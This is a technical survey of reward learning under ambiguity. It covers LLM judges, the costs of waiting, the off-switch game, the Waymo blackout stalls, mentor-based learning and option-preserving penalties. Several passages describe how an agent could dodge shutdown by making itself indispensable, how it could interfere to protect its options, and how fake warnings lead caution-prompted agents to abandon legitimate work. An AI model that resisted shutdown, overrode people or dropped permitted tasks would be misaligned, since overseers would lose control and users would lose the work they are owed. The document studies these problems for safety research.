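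When the researchers kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights from reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. With only 256 labels from each data source, learning new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four models they compared, but with all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four.

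The approach has limits when the candidates are rival extensions of a reward. The judges agreed much less on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, on which they agreed only 64.2% of the time when they disagreed about the better response. The list also has to include the attribute that separates the candidates. If nobody listed distance from the laptop, no weights would show that the coffee robot's owner cares about it. Weights that suit one setting may also be wrong in another. People or models preferred longer responses in one dataset and shorter ones in another.

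### Ambiguity that should stay visible

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that an AI judge can do harm even when its verdict is defensible. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally debate its meaning. For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts". A plain "yes" or "no" for the Bible conceals that it is a borderline case.

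More precise instructions help when a word has several distinct meanings, but they help less when its meaning is clear and its boundary isn't, because some cases will still fall near the boundary. In an experiment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, independently trained models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios, and their answers about what counts as humanity's benefit differed in 85% of them. Agreement wouldn't have removed the problem, because the models would still have chosen between reasonable readings and nobody would have seen that choice.

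People also settle ambiguous terms all the time, and an agent often has to choose one reading in order to act. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept both points. They worry that a single model can settle the same term for huge numbers of users, who may take its answer as final and have no way to appeal. A court that interprets a vague law must give reasons, and another court can overrule it. They make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often this harm occurs, but the argument applies strongly to learned rewards, where one verdict can affect every later decision.

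One reply is to have an AI judge read several paraphrases of the same policy. If its verdicts differ, a system can flag the case as borderline and send it to the people who wrote the policy. This takes little effort and needs no human labels. But the spread of verdicts measures how sensitive a model is to wording, which may have little to do with how far people disagree. Judges that share a blind spot will also give the same verdict on every version, so the system won't flag the case.

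Another response is to pass contested items to people, as He and colleagues recommend. This makes the choice visible only if the system records the disagreement. If it asks one person and stores one answer, it hides the ambiguity, just as an AI judge would. Asking several people for every answer they find acceptable would preserve more of it. Some questions may have no settled answer however many people respond, and the agent then needs a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

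### Which work to give a judge

The evidence supports using judges to label large numbers of ordinary comparisons if people check a sample and correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Judges can also describe how options differ and help find cases that people should see. In all of these uses, people still supply the information about what they want, and judges help make better use of their answers.

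There is no comparable support for letting an AI judge choose between rival extensions by itself. The designer would first need evidence that the judge's verdicts match what people want in cases where the extensions conflict, and a high score on other cases doesn't provide that. A judge's verdict on a contested item can count as one opinion among several, but it can't replace finding out how people's opinions are distributed.

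Checking a judge uses up some of the human answers it saves. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of correct labels needed to measure that model's performance. This doesn't contradict the much larger savings in *RLTHF*, which produces training labels instead of measuring performance. But an agent that wants to test whether it has learned the right reward may still have to wait for many answers from people.

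## Whether doing nothing is a safe default

An answer to a query can take seconds or days, and the agent needs a default action until it arrives. The most common default is to do nothing. A designer can make the coffee robot stand still without knowing what people value. Inaction is also usually reversible, unlike spilling coffee on a laptop, and it leaves the decision to the person. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) call inaction "intuitive and easy to specify" as a standard of comparison, but add that it causes problems when the world goes badly if left alone.

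### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to make the best-known argument for an agent that lets people stop it. A robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to a person, U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0.

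A rational person who knows U allows the plan only if U is positive. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot then gains

Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0))

by waiting, which is never negative. Suppose a new coffee route has a 70% chance of being worth 4 and a 30% chance of being worth −6. Taking it at once has an expected value of 1. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the person blocks the route if it is bad, so the robot gains 1.8.

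Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of "off" to zero "without loss of generality". Adding the same amount to every outcome does leave every choice unchanged. If "off" has some other value v, the gain from waiting is E[max(U, v)] − max(E[U], v), which still can't be negative but can be zero. Suppose the robot is driving a car on a motorway, its plan has the same two possible values, and switching it off is worth −8. A rational person would never press the switch, since even the lower of the two values is above −8. Waiting is then worth 1, the same as going ahead, so the off switch adds no protection.

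The game therefore doesn't establish that "off" is harmless. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this a separate requirement. They define zero as a neutral outcome and set three conditions:

- The agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- The agent ensures that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down.
- Shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

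Under the first two conditions, the agent does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down. Adding the third guarantees that it does no harm on average. Without the third, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a robot is holding a full cup over a laptop, cutting its power would cause a spill.

The value of inaction may also be unknown. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the status quo an uncertain value instead of zero. If the person chooses without error and the robot is uncertain, deferring to the person is still best. When the plan and the status quo look equally good, the gain from deferring under their formulas is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference in value. If only the plan is uncertain, with a standard deviation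 of 1, the gain is 0.40. If the status quo is equally and independently uncertain, the gain rises to 0.56. Not knowing the value of inaction can therefore be another reason to ask.

Neither version of the game gives the robot a reason to stay idle until the reply comes, because the reply is immediate in both. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a penalty for each message. An uncertain robot should then defer only if the expected gain exceeds that penalty, and a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers. But the penalty is for communicating and doesn't account for what happens in the world while the robot waits.

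### Never having acted and doing nothing from now on

Research on side effects examines inaction more closely. A side effect is a change that the reward fails to mention, such as a broken vase. One remedy is to penalise the agent for changing the world relative to a baseline:

R(s) − λ d(s, b).

Here R(s) is the ordinary reward for the agent's current state s, b is the state the baseline would have produced, d is the distance between s and b, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The baseline is often inaction, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that inaction is unsafe in tasks that need continuous control. A cleaning robot can usually stop at any time, but a car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing.

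"Doing nothing" also has several meanings, and the car's fate depends on which one a designer chooses:

| Meaning | Car parked when the agent took over | Car moving when the agent took over |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | A person drives it or leaves it parked | The person keeps driving |
| The agent has been idle since it took over | The car stays parked | Nobody steers after the handover |
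| The agent is idle from now on, at motorway speed | Nobody steers | Nobody steers |

An agent that is already driving can choose only the last of these, because the others would require a different past. Stopping may be dangerous even if never starting would have been harmless.

The same problem arises in slower tasks. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. An agent that stopped on the doorstep to ask a question would leave the vase at risk, so it should close the door before asking.

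In another example, the agent's task is to remove a vase from a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off and break if the agent does nothing. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent also has an incentive to put the vase back after collecting its reward, because that brings the world closer to the baseline. Measuring from the previous moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to close the front door. Lindner and colleagues found no baseline that handled both cases, and they consider finding a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem.

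### Measuring harm against a world without the agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a world without the agent to measure harm. Their baseline value V₀ is the expected score if nobody deploys the agent, including whatever people would go on to do for themselves. Their orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected score of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. For η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

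V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 0, a catastrophe requires only that the agent does no better than having no agent. At η = 1, the agent has destroyed everything that made the no-agent baseline better than an arbitrary world. In the paper's grid example, the baseline value V₀ is about 7.8 and the arbitrary-world value V⊥ is 0, so a score of 3.9 is halfway to full catastrophe. Roughly 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state the world is already in, and 3.7 from improvements people would still make.

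The paper also uses an example from Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The orthogonal value there could correspond to random blocks in place of a city, which is far worse than a robot knocking over one vase but better than a city built to be as hateful as possible. The scale therefore suits an agent that causes damage by pursuing the wrong goal, without aiming to do harm.

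By this measure, an agent can do harm by stopping. If it takes over a car and then lets go of the wheel, it scores below V₀, because without it a person would still be driving. If nobody else would have saved the vase on the conveyor belt, an agent that lets it fall off may score exactly V₀, which means it has neither helped nor done harm by this standard. The scale is meaningful only if V₀ is greater than V⊥, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases but not in every conceivable one.

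An incompetent agent can also score well for harmlessness. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) argues that when a phone-operating agent causes no harm, it may have chosen safely or may have been unable to act.

### When the candidates disagree about inaction

Candidate extensions can assign different scores to inaction, so waiting doesn't make an agent neutral between them. Suppose the coffee robot stops next to the laptop to ask whether it may pass. Stopping only delays the drink if the owner doesn't mind coffee near the laptop, but if the owner does mind, it keeps the coffee exactly where they don't want it. Similarly, while an AI police officer waits to ask whether a transplant surgeon is killing the patient, it is acting as if the newer definition of death were correct.

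Some cautious decision rules hide this choice. One such rule picks the action with the best worst-case score. In the earlier example, action A scores 10 and 0 under the two candidates, B scores 0 and 10, and the compromise C scores 7 under both, so the rule picks C. Adding 10 points to every score under the first candidate doesn't change that candidate's ranking of the actions. But B now scores 10 under both candidates, so the rule picks B instead. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to choose a zero point for each candidate, and Leike and colleagues likewise compare choosing a risk-averse policy to choosing a baseline.

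Giving inaction a score of zero under every candidate favours inaction, though it seems a natural choice. Suppose that, on the original scale, doing nothing scores 1 under the first candidate and 8 under the second. Every action then scores lower than inaction under one candidate, A by 8 points and B and C by 1 point each. The rule would keep the agent idle, with an expected score of 4.5, although C would score 7 whichever candidate is right.

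### What a wait costs

The same example can put a price on waiting. The agent scores 7 if it takes C now and 10 if it first gets a perfect answer, so the answer is worth 3. Suppose the person is free in half of all periods, at random, and replies in the first free one. The wait lasts one period with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on, which gives a mean of two periods. In general, if the person is free with probability p and each idle period costs k, waiting is worthwhile when

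k / p < expected value of information.

| Cost of each idle period | How often the person is free | Mean wait | Expected score from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of all periods | 2 periods | 8 | Wait |
| 2 | Half of all periods | 2 periods | 6 | Take C |
| 1 | One period in ten | 10 periods | 0 | Take C |

If the person is free half the time, the agent should wait only if it loses less than 1.5 per idle period. If the person's answer is right only 80% of the time, the answer is worth 1 and the limit falls to 0.5.

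Waiting can be the right decision and still turn out badly. Each period of waiting lowers the payoff by 1, and one wait in eight lasts more than three periods, which leaves the agent with less than the 7 that C would have given. Having already waited is no reason to give up, since on these assumptions the expected remaining wait is always two periods. In practice, though, a long silence suggests that the person is away, so the agent should lower its estimate of p.

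The candidates may also differ in how much reward the agent loses by waiting. If an idle period loses nothing under the first and 4 under the second, the average loss is 2 and the agent should take C. An agent that assumed inaction lost nothing would wait. These figures also assume that the agent can do nothing useful in the meantime.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person can work badly when many agents ask at once, as a fleet of driverless taxis showed in December 2025. The taxis needed help with traffic lights rather than a reward, but they faced the same choice between acting and waiting. On 20 December, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation.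 They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a burst of requests created a backlog, and in some cases the slow replies added to congestion.

The cars stood still by default while waiting. In a statement quoted by The Drive, Waymo said that some "remained stationary longer than usual" to confirm the state of a junction. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped well at first, until the growing number of checks overloaded the remote staff.

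Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials at a hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. A city supervisor also showed video there of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo had told the state regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Emergency staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and in at least one case spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

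Each request may have been reasonable by itself. Waymo introduced the checks in its early days on the road and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that each waited longer, and every stationary car made the delay worse for the traffic around it. In the calculation above, p fell and k rose. An agent that shares its human helpers with others therefore can't rely on how quickly they usually reply.

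Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The same information now helps resolve what had been a separate query from each car. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), saw the event as an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

Besides leaving decisions to people, inaction left them with work. At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that removing disabled cars depended too heavily on emergency crews, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

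### Other defaults

Doing nothing is only one possible default. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, recommend that an uncertain system prefer solutions that people have already used and approved. If there are none, it should choose something clearly permissible or ask for help. They accept inaction only "in cases where this is safe". The main alternatives would work as follows for the coffee robot:

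| Default | What the robot does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Stands still, holding the cup | Stopping is safe here and now |
| Last approved policy | Takes a route that the owner has already accepted | The situation hasn't changed in a way that matters |
| Hand over to a person | Gives the cup to the owner | Someone is present, able and ready |
| Designed stop | Puts the cup down away from the laptop, then stops | The designer foresaw the need for a safe place |

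The last approved policy works well as a default when the agent is unsure about a new plan in a familiar setting, but badly when the setting itself is new, because people approved the policy only for cases where the candidate rewards agreed. The CoinRun agent made this mistake when it kept following its approved policy of running to the right even though the coin had moved.

Handing over control requires a person who can take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A capable person may also be out of reach. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. The same event can therefore create the need for help and cut off access to it.

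Outsiders can trigger any default that halts an agent's work. Xiao (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* that telling agents to put caution first made them much more likely to abandon legitimate tasks after reading a fake warning.

A stop procedure designed for the domain avoids many of these problems. As the power cut continued, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Unlike a car stopped in a junction, a properly parked car can wait for hours without blocking a fire engine. But Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. The agent also has to start the procedure early enough, since a car already trapped in traffic may have nowhere to pull over.

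## Acting while a question is pending

The earlier comparison between waiting for an answer and settling for the compromise C assumed that the agent does nothing useful while it waits. Most agents can meanwhile do work that no answer would undo, avoid steps that rule out one of the candidates, and look for the answer elsewhere, withdrawing the question if they find it.

Even modest progress can change the decision. When each idle period lowered the score by 2, taking C for 7 was better than waiting. If useful work recovers half of that loss, waiting scores 8 and is the better choice.

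### The pie crust

Rohin Shah and his co-authors analysed plans of this kind in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Shah explained its main example on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes that first, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it.

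Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking the pie takes another, and Alice will be home in an hour. A robot that guesses finishes in two hours, with a one-in-three chance of making the right pie. A robot that stands idle until it can ask finishes the right pie in three hours. A robot that makes the crust first and asks when Alice gets home finishes the right pie in two hours, which is no longer than guessing takes.

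Many reward-learning systems can't make this plan because one module learns what the person wants and another acts on the result. Only the learning module can question Alice, and it can't make pastry. An assistance agent does both jobs in one module. It assumes that Alice's behaviour depends on a reward that she knows and the agent can't observe directly, and it tries to maximise that reward. Asking her a question is one of its actions, so it can plan to ask after making the crust.

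In symbols, let x be what the robot does before the answer, y the answer, and a what it does afterwards. The robot chooses x to maximise

Σ_y P(y) maxₐ E[R(x, a) | y].

This is the first term of the formula for the expected value of information, with an extra choice, x, made before the answer arrives. The robot chooses a after hearing the answer, y, so it can choose a different filling for each answer. The crust is a good choice of x because it leaves a good choice of a for every answer.

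Shah describes two other advantages. A separate learning module might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide from Martians, because both facts are part of her reward. An agent that also plans can put off these questions because it can tell that the answers are unlikely to matter soon. It can also learn by watching Alice, so if she comes home with a bag of cherries, it may not need to ask about the filling.

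The paper analyses ideal agents and leaves open how to build them. Earlier experiments with assistance were small, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant for building in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish their buildings. But a network trained in some other way won't necessarily plan around uncertainty about the goal, since it would have to learn for itself to stay uncertain.

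Preparation can also go wrong if the list of candidates omits the true reward. If Alice has just learned that she can't eat wheat, making the crust is a waste. The agent may also run out of work that is useful under every candidate. In a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, "get the coin" and "go right" both require running right at first, so an agent with a pending query can keep running, but it needs the answer by the time it reaches the coin. Until then, Gulati and colleagues' bound on the value of a late answer doesn't fall.

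### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that work on separate tasks and share one person they can ask. In its running example, a manager has several agents, each handling a purchase. Each agent hasn't been told one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be in records of earlier orders.

In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is free with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. An agent can keep working or searching while its question is pending, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. The goal is to minimise the total of four costs:

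- a delay cost w for each period in which a task is unfinished, higher for urgent tasks;
- a cost c for each search;
- a cost κ for each question sent, because it interrupts the manager;
- a cost η for each answer, because it takes the manager's time.

A withdrawn question therefore still costs κ but saves η.

Suppose the requirement is in the records with probability p, and that each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

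q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this falls from 30% for the first search to 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth. An agent with a pending question and no other work should search again, if the manager is busy, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what success saves. Success makes the manager's answer unnecessary and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures.

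One might expect an agent with other work to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that it can be better for it to ask sooner. Suppose w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, the manager is free half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the requirement, in which case one search finds it. The expected total costs are:

| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is busy |
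|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do would waste time waiting for an answer, so it should search the records before asking the manager. An agent with other work can keep working while the manager answers, whereas a search would take time away from that work. For this agent, asking at once raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75% but lowers the total cost.

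The difference is small here, and the best first move changes only when the chance of finding the requirement is between 42% and 52.5%. The pattern seems more general, though. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the best expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings the researchers examined.

Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect. In the second row of the table, an agent that must stop searching once it asks does better to search first. If it can withdraw the question, it does better to ask at once, so the manager answers more questions even though the total cost falls. A designer who judges agents by how rarely they interrupt people could therefore reject the better system.

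### Why the agents cannot be ranked one by one

Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on a question's own task is always optimal for choosing which of several pending questions to answer first. Their proof uses three tasks that have no other work left. In this example, the manager is always free, a single search finds any requirement that is in the records, and searches and questions use few resources.

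| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that the requirement is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the total cost is 6.100 when the manager answers A first and 6.135 when the manager answers B first. A is the more urgent task, and making B wait adds little to the total. When C is also waiting, the total is 7.650 with A first and 7.360 with B first. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the manager. If the manager answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer, leaving the manager free for C. No score that depends only on A and B can produce both orderings, because neither task changes when C joins them.

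The researchers' own method calculates how much more each pair of tasks costs when they share a manager than when each has its own. It adds these amounts to the costs of the separate tasks, and picks the plan with the lowest estimated total. They compared it with four alternatives on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks:

| Method | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise method instead |
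|---|---|---|
| Pairwise method | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent plans as if it had its own manager | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Agents that plan separately already come close to the optimum, so most of the 18–31% saving over the simple rules comes from deciding well when to search and when to ask. Coordination matters more as more agents compete for attention. In simulations, the pairwise method's advantage over separate planning grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

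The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchases, with a scripted manager that always gave the right answer. When the manager was available in only a quarter of periods and searching was expensive, the pairwise method saved an average of 11.2% over separate planning, though savings varied widely across the ten groups of tasks.

The model assumes throughout that every answer and every successful search is correct. An agent also can't act on a guess and redo the work later. The agents need to know the probability that the manager will be free, and when they underestimated this probability by 0.2, the pairwise method did slightly worse than separate planning.

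These assumptions suit a delivery deadline better than a learned reward. A search for what people meant by a reward will mostly turn up familiar cases, on which the candidates agree. It may also return an outdated answer, as when an AI police officer looks up "death" in an old law. But one answer about a reward could settle questions in many tasks at once, a benefit the model leaves out because each of its tasks has a separate requirement.

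### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, a bad decision has only added to a total loss. But some mistakes can't be made up for later, and an agent that learns by trying everything will eventually make one.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem is a minimal example. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent has T steps. Whatever rule the agent uses, at least one arrangement of the two actions sends it to Hell with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret, the reward it misses, is at least T/2. A longer run doesn't help, because the regret grows in proportion to time.

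Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, or that someone resets the agent from time to time. They can also judge an agent only by what it does after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead gives the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent aims to keep the chance of catastrophe over the whole run close to the mentor's. This is demanding because small risks add up. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 steps.

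In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. A guarantee is possible when the mentor's policy belongs to a family that is simple enough to learn. A family with finite VC dimension is simple enough if the environment can't concentrate too heavily on particular situations. Under these conditions, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as the run gets longer.

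The guarantee also depends on advice carrying over between similar situations, which the researchers call local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L, any two situations s and s′ must satisfy

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If a coffee robot's owner approved of it passing 50 cm from a laptop, passing at 49 cm should be nearly as safe.

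Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. At each step, their agent works as follows:

1. Predict what the mentor would do.
2. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If it is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and copy the reply.
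4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both provably grow more slowly than time. The agent can therefore become nearly self-sufficient without ever starting over. It never observes a reward, so a wrong learned reward can't mislead it, but it will copy any misconception the mentor has.

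The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million steps, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, the bound doesn't fall to 10% until the run is 10²² steps long. This is a worst-case bound, so a real agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

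The agent also has to measure how similar two situations are. In CoinRun, detectors of unfamiliar observations did poorly at a task like this. If the agent's similarity measure barely changes when the coin is moved, the agent will treat the level as familiar and won't ask a human.

The theorems' most important assumption for a pending query is that the mentor replies before the agent acts. A surgeon standing beside a surgical robot might reply in time, but the owner of a coffee robot may be in a meeting. The theorems help identify when an agent shouldn't act alone, but they don't cover what it should do until someone replies, so it still needs a safe way to pause.

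### Letting the mentor act

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can hand over single actions to an advisor. The danger is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover lost reward. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor might take that action. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the advisor takes only safe actions. If any hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take it, the agent lets the advisor act instead and learns from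 the result. It also drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret is at most proportional to H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates is at most proportional to H^(1/4). When H is 10,000, these powers are 1,000 and 10, but the constants left out can be large. With N hypotheses, the bound on delegations also grows as N^(3/2), which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

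| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Possible situations | Infinitely many, with a measure of similarity | Finitely many |
| What the agent knows at the start | The family that the mentor's policy belongs to | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true |
| What the mentor must be like | May make mistakes | Takes only safe actions, and sometimes the best one |
| What the agent approaches | The mentor's performance | The best possible performance |

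An agent can surpass its advisor in Kosoy's setting because a safe advisor doesn't have to be a good one. Someone who picks at random among safe actions would qualify, as long as they are likely enough to pick the best action. But guaranteeing safety is hard for a person in an unfamiliar situation. For example, the first surgeons to stop a patient's heart couldn't have guaranteed that doing so was safe.

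Kosoy's hypotheses also all share one known reward, so they don't represent rival extensions. The agent's check could still be useful when the reward is in doubt. An agent could act alone only if every surviving candidate reward implies that the person might take the same action, and hand control to the person otherwise. This resembles the Cohn, Atlas and Ladner rule for choosing questions, and it fails in the same way if the right reward isn't among the candidates.

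### Keeping options open

When nobody can reply in time and some work remains, the agent needs a way to compare what it could do in the meantime. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a measure that suits this purpose, although they designed it to prevent side effects. They reason that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks. For a state s, this reward is proportional to

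Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)],

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A task one step away counts for γ, and an impossible task counts for nothing.

An agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, so it can't follow the simpler rule of avoiding anything irreversible. A penalty that depends only on whether the agent can restore the starting state is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. A penalty that counts the future tasks an action prevents is higher for the fire, which prevents far more of them.

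A waiting agent could use the same score with the candidates as its future tasks, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three pies, γ is 0.9, and making the crust and adding the filling each take one step. The kitchen's score when she comes home depends on what the robot has done:

| State of the kitchen | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing done | 0.81 |
| Crust made | 0.90 |
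| Apple pie finished, with ingredients for another pie | 0.87 |
| Apple pie finished, with no flour left | 0.33 |

Making the crust is best, but guessing is nearly as good if the robot can start again. If apple had a probability of 80%, a finished apple pie would score 0.96 with spare flour and 0.80 without it. Acting on a likely guess can therefore be better than preparing when a wrong guess is easy to fix.

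The rule can itself encourage unwanted interference. If Alice's flatmate starts eating the last apples, apple pie will soon be impossible, so the robot has a reason to take the apples away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They remove it by comparing the robot's state with a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. In a world without chance, each task then counts for the lower of its values in the two states. The robot gets no credit for saving the apples, because the flatmate eats them in the baseline.

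In small grid worlds, this version avoided both side effects and interference. Without the baseline, the agent interfered, and a reward for reversibility failed to prevent side effects when the task required an irreversible step. The researchers prove that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere only when actions have predictable results. They leave the choice of baseline to the designer, which is difficult when doing nothing is dangerous. Under this rule, the robot gets no credit for preventing losses that would have happened anyway, so it has no reason to turn off the burner under a pan that Alice left on the stove.

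The action that keeps options open can change from one moment to the next. Suppose an AI police officer has asked whether a stopped heart counts as death, and a transplant is about to begin. If the patient can safely wait, postponing the operation keeps every option open. Once the surgeons have stopped the heart, interrupting them would kill a patient who is still alive under the newer definition, and would save nobody under the older one. The officer should then let them finish, since it can still make an arrest afterwards.
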